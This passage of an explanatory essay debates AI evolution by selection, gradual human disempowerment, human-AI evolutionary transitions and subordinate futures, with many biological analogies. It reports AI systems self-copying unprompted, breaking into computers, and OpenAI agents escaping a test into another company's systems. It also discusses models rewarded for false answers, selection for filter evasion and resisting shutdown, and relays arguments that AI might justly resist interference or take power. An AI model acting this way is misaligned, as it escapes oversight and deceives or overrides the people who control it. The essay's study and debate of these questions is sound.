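Boudry condensed his case into a commentary in PNAS, where he argued that the paper had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can test only how an AI system behaves, and that such tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AI systems broke into computers and installed copies there. They say that the ability to self-copy did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to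 begin.

AI systems that copy themselves would evolve by natural selection only if the copies differed in ways that their own copies inherited. An agent that edited its instructions before each copy would create such differences. The experiments are therefore a step toward an ecosystem of AI systems, but they don't show that one exists.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think AI systems could gain power over people by deceiving them. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who do. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in the biological sense because its genes spread when birds leave it alone. He argues that language models don't deceive in this sense, because nothing about a model's future copies depends on whether it fools anyone.

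That claim is too strong, because the protests that brought GPT-4o back show that a model's effect on its users can help determine whether it survives. Companies also train models on people's ratings, and Hendrycks points out that this rewards false answers whenever the raters share the mistake. Neither process requires the model to have goals. But both fall far short of the many generations of competition between deceptive and honest systems that Boudry would accept as Darwinian.

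Müller and colleagues further object that nobody controls the breeding of models whose weights are public, since anyone can modify and copy them. A company may select for obedience, and a later user may select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still domestication, with many breeders instead of one. Medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and they bred in many directions because they wanted different things. He is right that a criminal who breeds AI for fraud is making a human choice. But breeders under the same competitive pressure may all choose the same thing. A thousand insurers could each select the system that settles claims fastest, without any of them trying to produce a system that people can't follow.

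Boudry thinks domestication is working, because companies retrain models that misbehave and newer models score better on alignment tests. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and into another company's systems, an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated. The breakout suggests that domestication was not yet reliable, whether or not anything had evolved.

Both sides agree that people should not release self-replicating AI. They still disagree, mostly about how near the danger is. To make that judgment rely less on intuition, Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators measure an AI deployment's capacity to evolve, assessing both the model and the whole system around it. A chatbot that a company updates twice a year would presumably score low, far below a group of agents that rewrote and copied one another.

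### Who is responsible for what evolves

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to applying biological metaphors to engineered systems at all. She argues that engineers build AI and can build it differently, so they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for a product of true evolution, such as the cuckoo. She thinks people are responsible even when they affect their own biological evolution by deploying AI, because they can be aware of what they are doing. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, similarly questions accounts that present AI as a new species, and asks how they affect the way the public sees AI.

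In the insurance example, the insurer's managers buy an AI system, see it refuse too many valid claims and keep it. The risk is that they could then attribute their own decisions to market selection. Boudry similarly argues that it would be misleading to describe cigarettes as manipulating smokers, because tobacco companies designed them to be addictive.

Bryson's objection is about how people should talk and whom they should hold responsible, and it doesn't show that selection is absent. A hospital is responsible for overusing antibiotics, but the bacteria still evolve resistance. Evolutionary reasoning can help assign responsibility by directing attention to whoever sets the criteria that AI systems must meet. When thousands of buyers set those criteria together, each may contribute very little, and perhaps only a government can change them.

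### Obedient AI and delegating firms

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends very little on AI systems evolving by natural selection. The two insurers in the earlier game delegate to AI systems for profit, and those systems need no goals of their own. Selection among firms doesn't require selfish AI either, so firms that delegate could take over an economy even if every AI system in it were docile.

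Successful domestication might even speed up gradual disempowerment. A manager who suspects her AI system of lying has a reason to keep human reviewers, but after ten years with an obedient and accurate system, she has much less reason to pay for them. If Boudry and Friederich are right, people have less reason to fear that AI will seize power, and they may become more willing to give it power.

The argument also does not require AI to resemble an animal. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, warns against expecting advanced AI to behave like living things, because engineers made it and evolution did not give it a drive to reproduce. Customers could lose their say over an insurer's decisions even if the insurer's AI system had no drives.

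Selfish AI would make more difference to whether people could recover their influence. A government that ordered insurers to restore human review would have to overcome the insurers' objections, the cost, and the shortage of people who still knew the work, even if the systems were obedient. If competition had favoured systems that avoided being switched off, the government would also have to overcome the systems' resistance.

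## Insect colonies, merged cells and the loss of independence

Parasites and domesticated animals stay separate from their hosts or owners, but some other organisms have become parts of a larger one. The cells of a human body descend from cells that lived alone, and honeybee workers descend from bees that each built a nest and raised their own young. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units lose much of their independence and become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. A few biologists think that people and AI could join in a similar way, and that people might not be in control.

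### How workers come to serve a colony

A species is eusocial if adults of different generations live together, share the care of the young, and leave most of the breeding to a few members. Ants, termites and some bees and wasps meet these conditions, and *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* adds certain aphids, thrips, shrimps and beetles. Naked mole-rats are disputed. According to *The naked truth*, fewer than 1% of them could breed in laboratory colonies, but they don't form specialised castes before they mature, so the strictest definitions exclude them.

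The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called an ant colony a superorganism. He compared the queen to an egg and the castes to the tissues of a body, as *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* recounts. The word now usually means a colony so integrated that natural selection acts on it much as it does on a single organism. A honeybee colony reproduces when the old queen leaves with a swarm of workers and one of her daughters takes over the nest. Successful colonies produce more daughter colonies, which resemble them.

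Workers have few or no offspring, so it isn't obvious how natural selection could produce them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's answer was that a worker can also pass on her genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the condition for helping to spread:

*b* × *r*_s > *c* × *r*_o

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings the worker raises by helping, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and *r*_s and *r*_o are her relatedness to her siblings and to her offspring. If her parents mate only with each other, *r*_s and *r*_o both average 0.5, so giving up four offspring to raise five extra siblings is worthwhile. If every sibling had a different father, *r*_s would fall to 0.25 and she would have to raise more than eight extra siblings. Worker castes did first arise in nests founded by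 a single female with a single mate.

Relatedness doesn't remove every conflict. In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. She is more closely related to a son (0.5) than to a brother (0.25), so selection favours laying her own eggs. But if the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages 0.15, which is lower than her relatedness to a brother, so selection favours stopping the other workers from laying.

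Workers in many species stop each other from breeding by removing eggs that other workers have laid or attacking workers whose ovaries are developing. The queen doesn't have to order this policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes a second possible reason for it, which is that breeding by workers makes the whole colony less productive. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports research supporting that explanation.

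Unlike the workers in an insect colony, an insurance company's employees are not sisters, and they do not give up having children to help someone else reproduce.

### Unions of kin and unions of unlike partners

The members of a hive are relatives, and so are the cells of a human body, which all descend from one fertilised egg. But each of those cells descends from two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that began to live as one cell more than a billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. The cell's nucleus now holds most of the genes that mitochondria need.

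These partners were unrelated, but their interests came to coincide because neither could reproduce without the other, much as a parasite that passes only from parent to child needs its host to have children. Conflict could still arise if an offspring inherited mitochondria from both parents and the two sets competed. In most animals this doesn't happen, because only the mother passes them on.

Biologists call unions of kin "fraternal" and unions of unlike partners "egalitarian", even when the partners end up unequal, as mitochondria and their host cells did. People and AI could only form an egalitarian union. They would lack the relatedness that makes a worker bee's service worthwhile, so the union would depend entirely on whether they came to reproduce together.

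### Bees that went back to living alone

Some eusocial insects have returned to solitary life. About 800 of the roughly 4,500 species of sweat bee are eusocial, according to *The Significance of Genetic Relatedness and Nest Sharing on the Worker‐Worker Similarity*, but their colonies are loose. A queen founds the nest alone each spring, and her workers often drift into other nests. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007) cite evidence in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* that eusociality arose three times in these bees and disappeared as many as twelve times. *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality* compares the genomes of 17 species and finds traces of both the gains and the losses, including stretches of DNA where selection seems to have relaxed after bees gave up social life.

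As far as biologists know, ants, termites and honeybees have never returned to solitary life since their ancestors became social more than 65 million years ago. Some ant species have lost their workers, but *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* notes that most of them are social parasites. Like *Tetramorium inquilinum*, they still depend on a colony, but it belongs to another species.

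In the 1970s the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that social insects can pass a point of no return. He and Bert Hölldobler later proposed that a species reaches it when workers evolve bodies distinct from the queen's. By then so many traits depend on one another that losing one would be fatal unless the others also changed. Jacobus Boomsma, whose theory Bourke reviews, likewise thinks a superorganism begins when workers' roles become irreversibly fixed as they develop.

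Chenoweth and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because of allodapine bees. Their colonies rarely have more than ten females, and in almost every species any female can nest and breed alone. Yet they have been social for at least 40 million years. Biologists had thought that one African species was not social, but just over half of the 52 nests the researchers collected contained more than one adult female, and larger groups had more young.

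The likely reason is that allodapine larvae grow up in an open tunnel and need regular feeding, so predators can take them whenever a lone mother goes out to forage. A sweat bee usually seals each egg in a cell with all the food it will need. An allodapine mother has all the skills to live alone, but her young are much less likely to survive if she does.

An insurer could be in the same position as the allodapine bee. Even if it kept enough skilled reviewers to decide every claim, competition could stop it from using them. To make delegation reversible, firms would need both the skills and some protection from competition while they worked more slowly, such as a law that applied to all of them.

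### An AI that children inherit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considered both kinds of union for people in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He regards a human hive as very improbable. One society may expand and replace another, but unlike hives, societies don't produce daughter societies that resemble them.

A government could try to force the change by assigning everyone to a group, forbidding people to move or have children outside it, and splitting each successful group in two. Selection could then act on groups, but only while an outsider enforced the rules, since individuals would gain by breaking them. A group would become a true hive if one woman bore all its children, a possibility Rainey calls "infinitely remote".

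A union between humans and AI would need much less. If the law required everyone to have a personal AI system, and required parents to copy what their system had learned onto each child's device, children would inherit their parents' AI along with their genes. Person-AI pairs would then meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, even though the AI could not reproduce by itself.

For example, one family's system might encourage its members to marry young and have many children, while another's might encourage long careers. The first system would become more common even if nobody preferred it. Rainey expects selection to favour human-AI pairs that worked well together, until people could no longer manage without the AI and would pass it on without any law requiring it.

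He calls the law a scaffold, an outside arrangement that makes a group reproduce before it has evolved any way to do so. His example from nature is a pond where microbes cling to reeds to reach oxygen at the surface, forming a mat around each reed. When a mat grows too heavy, it dies, and cells from another mat settle on the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so successful mats reproduce even though their cells have not evolved to live in groups.

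Rainey argues that people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster than people and earlier tools did, because AI learns from its user and responds at once. He is answering the objection that people have always handed down tools. A good hammer can also help its owner survive, and people and hammers have shaped each other over many generations.

### Red and green bacteria

Rainey's paper includes an experiment that demonstrates a scaffold. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They put equal numbers of both into each of 60 small wells, so every community looked yellow.

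After 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used each sample to start a new one, giving 60 in total. They did this for 35 cycles. In one version they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, and in the other they chose 30 at random.

Green cells grow faster than red ones. When the researchers chose communities at random, green cells had taken over every one by the end, but when they chose by colour, the communities stayed mixed. The communities varied by chance, because a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture usually contains 40 to 60 green ones. By keeping the best half each time, the researchers could repeatedly undo the green cells' advantage.

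The experiment is good evidence that selection between groups can overcome selection within them, but weaker evidence for the later steps of Rainey's argument. He doesn't report that the bacteria evolved their own way of keeping the mixture even. He predicts that they would if selection continued, relying on a mathematical model in which the two types evolved to correct their proportions and kept doing so after the scaffold was removed.

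There is also nobody selecting among people as the researchers selected among the communities, by discarding half of them every two days. Their 35 cycles took ten weeks, while 35 human generations would take about 900 years. Equally strong selection would mean that half of all families left no descendants in each generation.

### Three routes to a union

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg made a broader case in the journal PNAS in September 2025. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the article's opening, which describes an imagined worldwide AI system that never copies itself. In this scenario, competition embeds the system in institutions, where it learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists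 regard as early signs. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and people are coming to rely on them for memory and decisions. In a full union, people might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

These signs are evidence of influence and dependence, which are far from enough to make a new individual. Households depend on the electricity grid, and it affects where they live and work, but a household and the grid don't reproduce as a unit.

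Mitochondria began as a separate form of life, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses this weakness in the comparison by looking for cases where a lineage produced a new component from within. The most striking are cancers that spread between animals. A facial tumour in Tasmanian devils began as one devil's cells and now evolves as a separate lineage. Rainey suggests that such a component could also rejoin its maker as part of a larger individual, and describes three routes for AI.

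| Route | How the AI lasts | Whether people and AI reproduce as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Companies retrain and update it | No, but it affects which people leave more descendants |
| Separate AI lineages | AI systems copy themselves and evolve | Yes, if they become reliably coupled to people |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to their children | Yes, once something makes the inheritance reliable |

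Today's chatbots fit the first route. The second would require the kind of evolving AI that Boudry thinks is still far off. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual, but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he is setting out conditions for such a union, not predicting it.

Rainey also suggests that businesses could become the larger unit. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. Suppose Alder, the insurer in the earlier game, stores its claims rules, training materials and management routines in one AI system. It could then copy the system to another city, where the copy would hire local people and build a similar company. Fast-food chains already do something like this with a manual, but an AI system could copy far more of how a firm works. If copies did best when their staff followed the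 system's instructions, firms would increasingly hire and keep people who complied.

People would have no special claim to run such a union just because they made AI. Rainey points out that the archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the cell, while the bacterium's line became the mitochondria. Control went to the partner better placed to coordinate the cell. He writes that in a union with AI, people might be left with "an essential but subordinate role".

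### Grain and the first farmers

The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall argue that people have already been through a change of this kind, and that it began when they took up farming more than ten thousand years ago. They call it a transition to ultrasociality, meaning life in very large groups whose members divide up the work and depend on one another to survive.

According to Krall (2023) in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, the world had perhaps six to ten million foragers when farming began, and each knew how to feed themselves. Grain changed this because people could store it. Harvests were uncertain, so farmers grew as much as they could, and in good years the surplus fed potters, soldiers and priests. More specialised work and more food led to more people, who needed more grain. Some ants and termites that farm fungus have gone through a similar cycle.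 Krall concedes that people are not a superorganism in the way these insects are, and uses the term "economic superorganism" for what people and the insects share.

She says that farming reduced, and perhaps ended, people's independence in material life. Commentators on an earlier article by Gowdy and Krall disputed the comparison with insects on this point, arguing that people and ants lose autonomy in different ways. A leafcutter ant's job depends largely on her body size, which is fixed once she is an adult, whereas a farmer's son can learn to be a potter. Medieval lords did stop serfs from leaving the land, but they needed laws and force to do it, and later generations abolished those laws.

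Krall's argument is stronger for humanity as a whole, because eight billion people can't go back to foraging, even if any one farmer might have. Farming is therefore a good example of a change that became irreversible while people's bodies and abilities stayed much the same.

People's dependence on wheat is a weak example of subordination to a partner, because wheat makes no decisions. The kings and landlords who took the farmers' grain were other people, and farmers sometimes overthrew them. An AI system that ran production could be both what people depended on and what made the decisions.

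### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with a hive is weak because people still have their own children. Unlike liver cells, they can also change jobs, emigrate and campaign against the rules they live under. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduce a collection of papers on whether human society is becoming a higher-level individual, and acknowledge that the field is still largely speculative.

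Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks the idea is mistaken. He accepts that societies have become larger and more specialised, and that their members depend on one another more than ever, but argues that a society that can't reproduce is not a unit of selection in the required sense. Societies compete mainly by growing or lasting longer. An aspen can take over a hillside in the same way, by spreading from its roots without leaving any seedlings. Growth can replace one kind of society with another, but it is much worse than reproduction at building up complex adaptations, because there are too few offspring to select among.

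Nejad Kourki also sets out the biologist Daniel McShea's objections. A cell belongs to one body, but a person may belong to a family, a company, a church and a nation that want different things. People's roles depend mostly on their behaviour, which they can reverse. Parts of a larger organism tend to become simpler, as mitochondria did when they lost genes, but there is little evidence that this has happened to people.

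Another difficulty is Boomsma's argument that superorganisms arise only from closed groups, which no new genes can enter after the founders have paired for life. Human societies are open, since people move and marry outsiders. A union with AI would be open too if people could switch systems whenever they liked.

Rainey's inherited AI would also spread very slowly. If it gave families 10% more surviving children than others had, those families would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to grow from 1% of the population to half. Few families would keep using inherited software for that long. Companies also update their systems for all users at once, so a child's AI would resemble the neighbours' about as much as the parents'. That would leave selection with few inherited differences between families to act on.

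The business version avoids several of these problems. A firm could copy its AI system to a new branch in a month, so business units could go through hundreds of generations in one human lifetime. People would not have to evolve, because firms could select them by hiring and firing. Employees could still resign, but that would help them only if some other employer worked differently. Otherwise, like the allodapine bee, they would be worse off if they left.

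But firms don't need offspring to disempower people. The earlier sums about market share showed that firms that delegate can take over an economy just by growing. Nejad Kourki's objection therefore counts against the idea of a human–AI organism, but not much against gradual disempowerment. It does make it seem less likely that firms will come to shape their staff as closely as a hive shapes its workers.

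Carmel, who thinks society may be becoming an individual, predicts that its control over its members will increase. But David Graeber and David Wengrow, whom Nejad Kourki cites, argue that several of the earliest cities were complex without strong central control. Nejad Kourki also worries that if people took the loss of autonomy to be a law of nature, they might stop resisting it and so help make the prediction true.

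### Better off by whose measure

Hochberg thinks a union with AI would not necessarily be threatening. He says many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Rainey, by contrast, says the human hive would be "truly horrific" to people alive today.

They use different measures. Stability and complexity are properties of the whole, which can have both while its parts do badly. If we count descendants instead, the mitochondria did extremely well, since they now live in almost every animal and plant cell. Early farmers also grew in number, although many of their skeletons show worse teeth and more disease than those of foragers. By Hamilton's rule, a worker bee that dies defending her nest may have done well too. None of these measures shows whether a person's life has got better or worse.

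A person's own judgement would still matter even if she belonged to a larger unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to Rainey and Hochberg that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. Someone may be unable to find her way without a navigation system, but the system is still outside her thinking and her goals are still her own. Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI, and finds no evidence that anyone has reached the highest, in which the two would jointly maintain and revise the same memories. People could therefore become parts of a unit that reproduced as a whole, while each still had a separate point of view and reasons to object.

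Being part of a larger whole doesn't have to make someone worse off. Most people today could not make their own antibiotics, yet they live much longer than foragers did. Their dependence doesn't make them subordinate, because patients can sue a hospital and voters can help change the laws that govern it. Mitochondria lost any comparable power when control passed to the nucleus. People who joined with AI would be in a position like that of mitochondria only if they could no longer challenge its decisions.

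People's own judgement might also become harder to trust. Suppose Alder's branches spend thirty years keeping employees who like following the system's instructions and dismissing those who argue. Most of the remaining staff would then say in a survey that they were content. They could be sincere, but the survey would leave out everyone who had been dismissed for arguing.

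## Whether a comfortable subordinate life would be a loss

Suppose Alder's contented staff are also safe, healthy and rich, and so is everyone else. AI systems run the insurers, the ministries and the courts, and people live on the proceeds. They choose their friends, hobbies and holidays, but they make no important decisions about their society and can't regain the power to make them. Some writers think this future could be good, while others think it would be a disaster even if nobody suffered.

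### The case for accepting decline

Duvenaud treats the English aristocrats' lost share of the nation's wealth as a warning, but the AI researcher Matthew Barnett finds their example reassuring. He points out that few people now regret their decline. Many aristocrats went on living comfortably, and industry made most other people better off. Barnett thinks humanity could lose power relative to AI just as peacefully, even if AI systems had aims of their own, and that this could be good overall.

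His argument needs three premises: that AI systems can gain without people losing, that people keep a decent life after losing power, and that AI systems have interests that count morally.

Arithmetic supports the first premise. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world where people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 1%, their income would grow tenfold, though they might still be outbid for land.

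Barnett (2020) bases the second premise on law. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a long-running thread of forum posts, he predicts that AI systems will campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing governments. He expects that genetically engineered humans would also work within existing institutions, though they might be cleverer than everyone else. Any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them.

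One critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a law that kept people out of their habitats. The question points to a weakness in the comparison with citizens, who uphold the law partly because they need its protection themselves. AI systems might need property law among themselves without needing it to cover people, much as European settlers enforced one another's land titles while ignoring those of the people already there.

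The third premise depends on what AI systems are. Barnett thinks they will probably be conscious, and that they will share many human moral concepts because they learn from human writing. He would give them some control of the future, as he would human children, whose values also differ from their parents'. If AI systems are not conscious, and only conscious experience matters, a flourishing AI economy benefits nobody except the people who still receive something from it.

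If Barnett is right, people may have to choose between harming a highly intelligent AI by keeping it obedient and letting it resist them. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues, from a theory of ethics descended from Aristotle, that such an agent flourishes only by pursuing complex projects of its own, which requires some willingness to resist arbitrary interference. That argument strengthens Barnett's moral case but weakens his assurance that people would stay comfortable, since an AI might put its own projects first.

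The aristocrats' descendants gave up their privileges but remained citizens, with the same rights as the people who had displaced them. People in the comfortable future would lack that equal citizenship. Barnett's comparison is therefore most persuasive for a future in which people and AI systems govern together, and much less so if people have no say at all.

### A kind uncle and no lease

A student lives rent-free in her uncle's flat. He is generous and never tells her what to do, but she has no lease and nowhere else to go, and he could evict her tonight. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, she is free. Yet she may start laughing at his jokes and keeping quiet about politics. A tenant with a lease is more secure, even if her landlord is ruder, because a court will stop him from evicting her on a whim.

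Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that the uncle dominates the student. Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another party could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A government that taxes people need not dominate them if they can challenge the tax and vote the government out. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, in which the doors must be open and there must be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

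In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) applies this idea to AI far more intelligent than people. Many researchers hope to make such AI care about human welfare. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would be unfree, because the AI could still override people whenever it chose.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. Pettit's test also requires that people be able to stop a government that fails to persuade them, by overthrowing it if necessary, and a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any revolt. Sparrow argues that people would also be unfree under an AI that was certain never to want to harm them, because it would still be able to. They would be free only if the AI were incapable of turning on them. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and warns that an AI with a permanently fixed idea of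 human interests would be dangerous if that idea were slightly wrong.

The distinction between an AI that never will harm people and one that never can is hard to sustain. The student has reason to worry because an uncle can change his mind. If an AI's motives truly could not change, depending on it would be more like depending on the sun, which could ruin us but doesn't dominate anyone. Sparrow's argument is stronger for any AI that people are likely to build, because they couldn't be sure its motives were permanent.

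### Constitutions and rival AI systems

The tenant's lease protects her because a court can enforce it against her landlord. A constitution might protect people from AI in the same way if someone could enforce it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) doubts that people could. He applies six tests to a superintelligent governor, including whether people can hold it accountable, correct it and contest its decisions, and he concludes that it fails four. He thinks better institutions could remedy two of the failures, for example by limiting which matters the AI may decide. He sees no such remedy for the other two, which are domination and the difficulty of justifying decisions to people who can't follow the reasoning.

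In an ordinary state, a court may catch what an auditor misses. Rost argues that these safeguards would start to fail together under a superintelligence, because they all depend on people being able to tell what it is doing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can keep meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system. Patients, for example, judge hospitals by how many people recover. Voters could similarly tell whether the trains ran and the hospitals worked, but they would have much more trouble judging a policy whose effects would take forty years to appear, or results that only the AI could measure.

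Dividing power among several AI systems could help. The student would be freer if three uncles each offered her a flat, because she could leave one flat for another. Citizens might vote every four years on which of three AI systems should run the government, with the other two ready to remove an incumbent that lost and refused to leave. People would then have real power over their governors as long as the systems enforced the vote, but they would lose it if the systems agreed to ignore the result.

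Rivalry between AI systems could also make people's comfort less secure. One reader of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* suggested that a single AI with no competitors might leave the Earth to humans, whereas fifty AI systems fighting over resources might have none to spare for them. A constitution would therefore have to stop the systems from colluding against people and from competing in ways that harm them. It would remove domination only if people could still enforce both rules.

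### Dogs, rabbits and gorillas

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow reads this as a description of slavery, but many pets seem to have good lives.

The economics writer Noah Smith is less sure that people would be safe. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he writes that when his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, he needed only a plaster, but a tiger's bite would have killed him. People mostly keep animals weaker than themselves so that they can train or restrain them, and Smith thinks living with AI will be like sleeping next to a tiger.

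Smith has also suggested, more hopefully, that AI systems might treat people as "well-cared-for pets". In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, Boudry asks why AI systems would want to dominate people or keep pets at all. He can imagine a superintelligent system that understands everything but has no desires.

That is a good answer to the fear that AI will seize power because it is clever. But people who delegated every decision to obedient systems could become as helpless as pets without any AI wanting to own them. This is also a problem for Sparrow, because the uncle dominates the student only if he can decide to evict her. If AI systems had no will of their own, people might lose control of their society without acquiring a master. Or their masters might be the people who controlled the AI, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns.

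The Mercatus Center commentary that compared AI to urban freeways also predicts that AI is more likely to domesticate people than to exterminate them, as people turned wolves into companions. In its scenario, AI systems secure their own survival by rewarding human "champions and partners", who might equally be called vassals.

Domesticated animals lose control over their reproduction. Owners neuter dogs and take puppies from their mothers, and breeders have given pugs flat faces that make it hard to breathe. A pug can feel short of breath, but it can't know that other dogs breathe easily or that people chose the shape of its face. A healthy dog also can't know that its owner is thinking of having it put down. Klee, in *The place of humans in machine society*, describes his dog Jasper, who drinks from a sink he can't operate and eats from a container he can't open. Jasper can notice an empty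 bowl, but he doesn't know how precarious the arrangement is.

People could understand such an arrangement, at least at first, so they would lose more by being kept than a dog does. They could also misjudge it. In the Mercatus commentary, a father describes how easily he can justify the hours he spends on Twitter, while his children look up and see him staring at a piece of plastic and glass. If everyone depended on AI to the same degree, nobody could see the dependence from the outside as his children do.

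Wild animals can also be at people's mercy. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes Stuart Russell's observation that gorillas have essentially no future beyond what people allow them. Gorillas in a well-run reserve may be healthy and well fed, but people will largely decide whether there are any gorillas in a hundred years.

### Learning to like it

Kulveit warns in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right. If he is correct, asking people whether they are happy would reveal as little as the survey of Alder's staff.

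Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can get. In Aesop's fable, the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives the graver example of slave owners in the American South, who defended slavery by claiming that some slaves were happy. The claim was self-serving, but even a slave who was sincerely content would still have been a slave. The essay concludes that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy.

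That conclusion is too strong if it covers every loss. Soldiers accept orders for a few years in return for pay, and patients accept anaesthetics, but they agree beforehand and the loss is temporary. The slave owners tried to justify a permanent loss by pointing to how its victims felt afterwards.

Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* has a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten. It comes to the table and recommends parts of itself. One diner is horrified, and his friends ask whether he would rather eat an animal that didn't want to be eaten. In an earlier Human Progress essay, Boudry says developers should aim for this level of submission in AI, so that it never resists being switched off.

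Anyone who accepts that reasoning for AI that can suffer or flourish will find it harder to reject for people whose culture has taught them to obey. One important difference is that the cow never wanted anything else, while people alive today want a say in their future, so a culture that removed that wish would be overriding them. Their great-grandchildren might never have had the wish, so the complaint in their case would have to be that somebody had deprived them of the chance to form it.

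Later approval can still be some evidence that a change was good. Children who resist learning to read are usually glad afterwards that someone taught them, and one reader of Kulveit's essay suggested that future people might see merging with technology as we see elementary education. Kulveit's warning can't settle the matter by itself, because any contentment would then count as a symptom of the problem. By the same reasoning, Barnett's argument would look like an early product of the culture Kulveit fears, but that is no reason to think the argument is wrong.

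How people came to be content matters more than how content they are. Suppose two towns let AI systems govern them, and ten years later 95% of residents in each say they are satisfied. In one town, people still read newspapers that criticise the arrangement, visit neighbouring towns that govern themselves, and could vote to end AI rule. In the other, the AI chooses the news and the school lessons. Satisfaction in the first town is good evidence that the change was worthwhile. In the second town it can't justify the change, because it shows only that people feel satisfied, which a drug could also achieve.

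### What a benevolent AI would leave unsolved

People who object to a comfortable subordinate life may worry about insecurity, lost self-government or lost potential. A reliably benevolent AI would affect each of these differently.

The objection that a comfortable subordinate life is insecure fails if the AI really is reliable, because the comfort won't end. People might still be afraid if they couldn't confirm that the AI was reliable, but a good enough proof would address that fear too.

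Lost potential is harder to assess because people mean different things by "potential". If humanity's potential consists of long lives, knowledge and great art, a benevolent AI might help people reach more of it than they could alone. If Barnett is right about AI consciousness, the achievements of AI systems would count as well. But if someone means what people could achieve by their own choices, as a climber wants to reach a summit without a helicopter, the objection is about self-government.

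Humans subordinate to a perfectly benevolent AI would still lose self-government. If a man's father chose his job, his home and his wife, and always chose better than he would have, most people would think the son had lost something important, even if he was happy. Proving that the father's judgement was excellent would not answer the complaint, which is that the son never gets to use his own.

Voters share control with one another as equals, and a grievance that enough of them share can bring down a government. Giving up that control could therefore be a loss, even though one voter among fifty million decides almost nothing. One reader, commenting on *AI 161 Part 2*, doubted that people should still be setting economic policy once superintelligence exists, but could imagine a good future in which an AI only enforced some hard boundaries. People inside them might run their own towns, schools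 and courts, and would then keep much of the self-government that the man with the perfect father lacks.

How much the loss matters depends on what people would get in exchange. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. A population facing a plague that only AI could stop might reasonably agree. But it would have much less right to agree for its descendants, who would inherit the arrangement after the plague ended and be unable to undo it.

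## Whether the outcome is inevitable

People can weigh the gains and losses of a subordinate life only if they have a choice about it. Some writers think competition has already determined the outcome, but they don't all mean the same thing by "inevitable".

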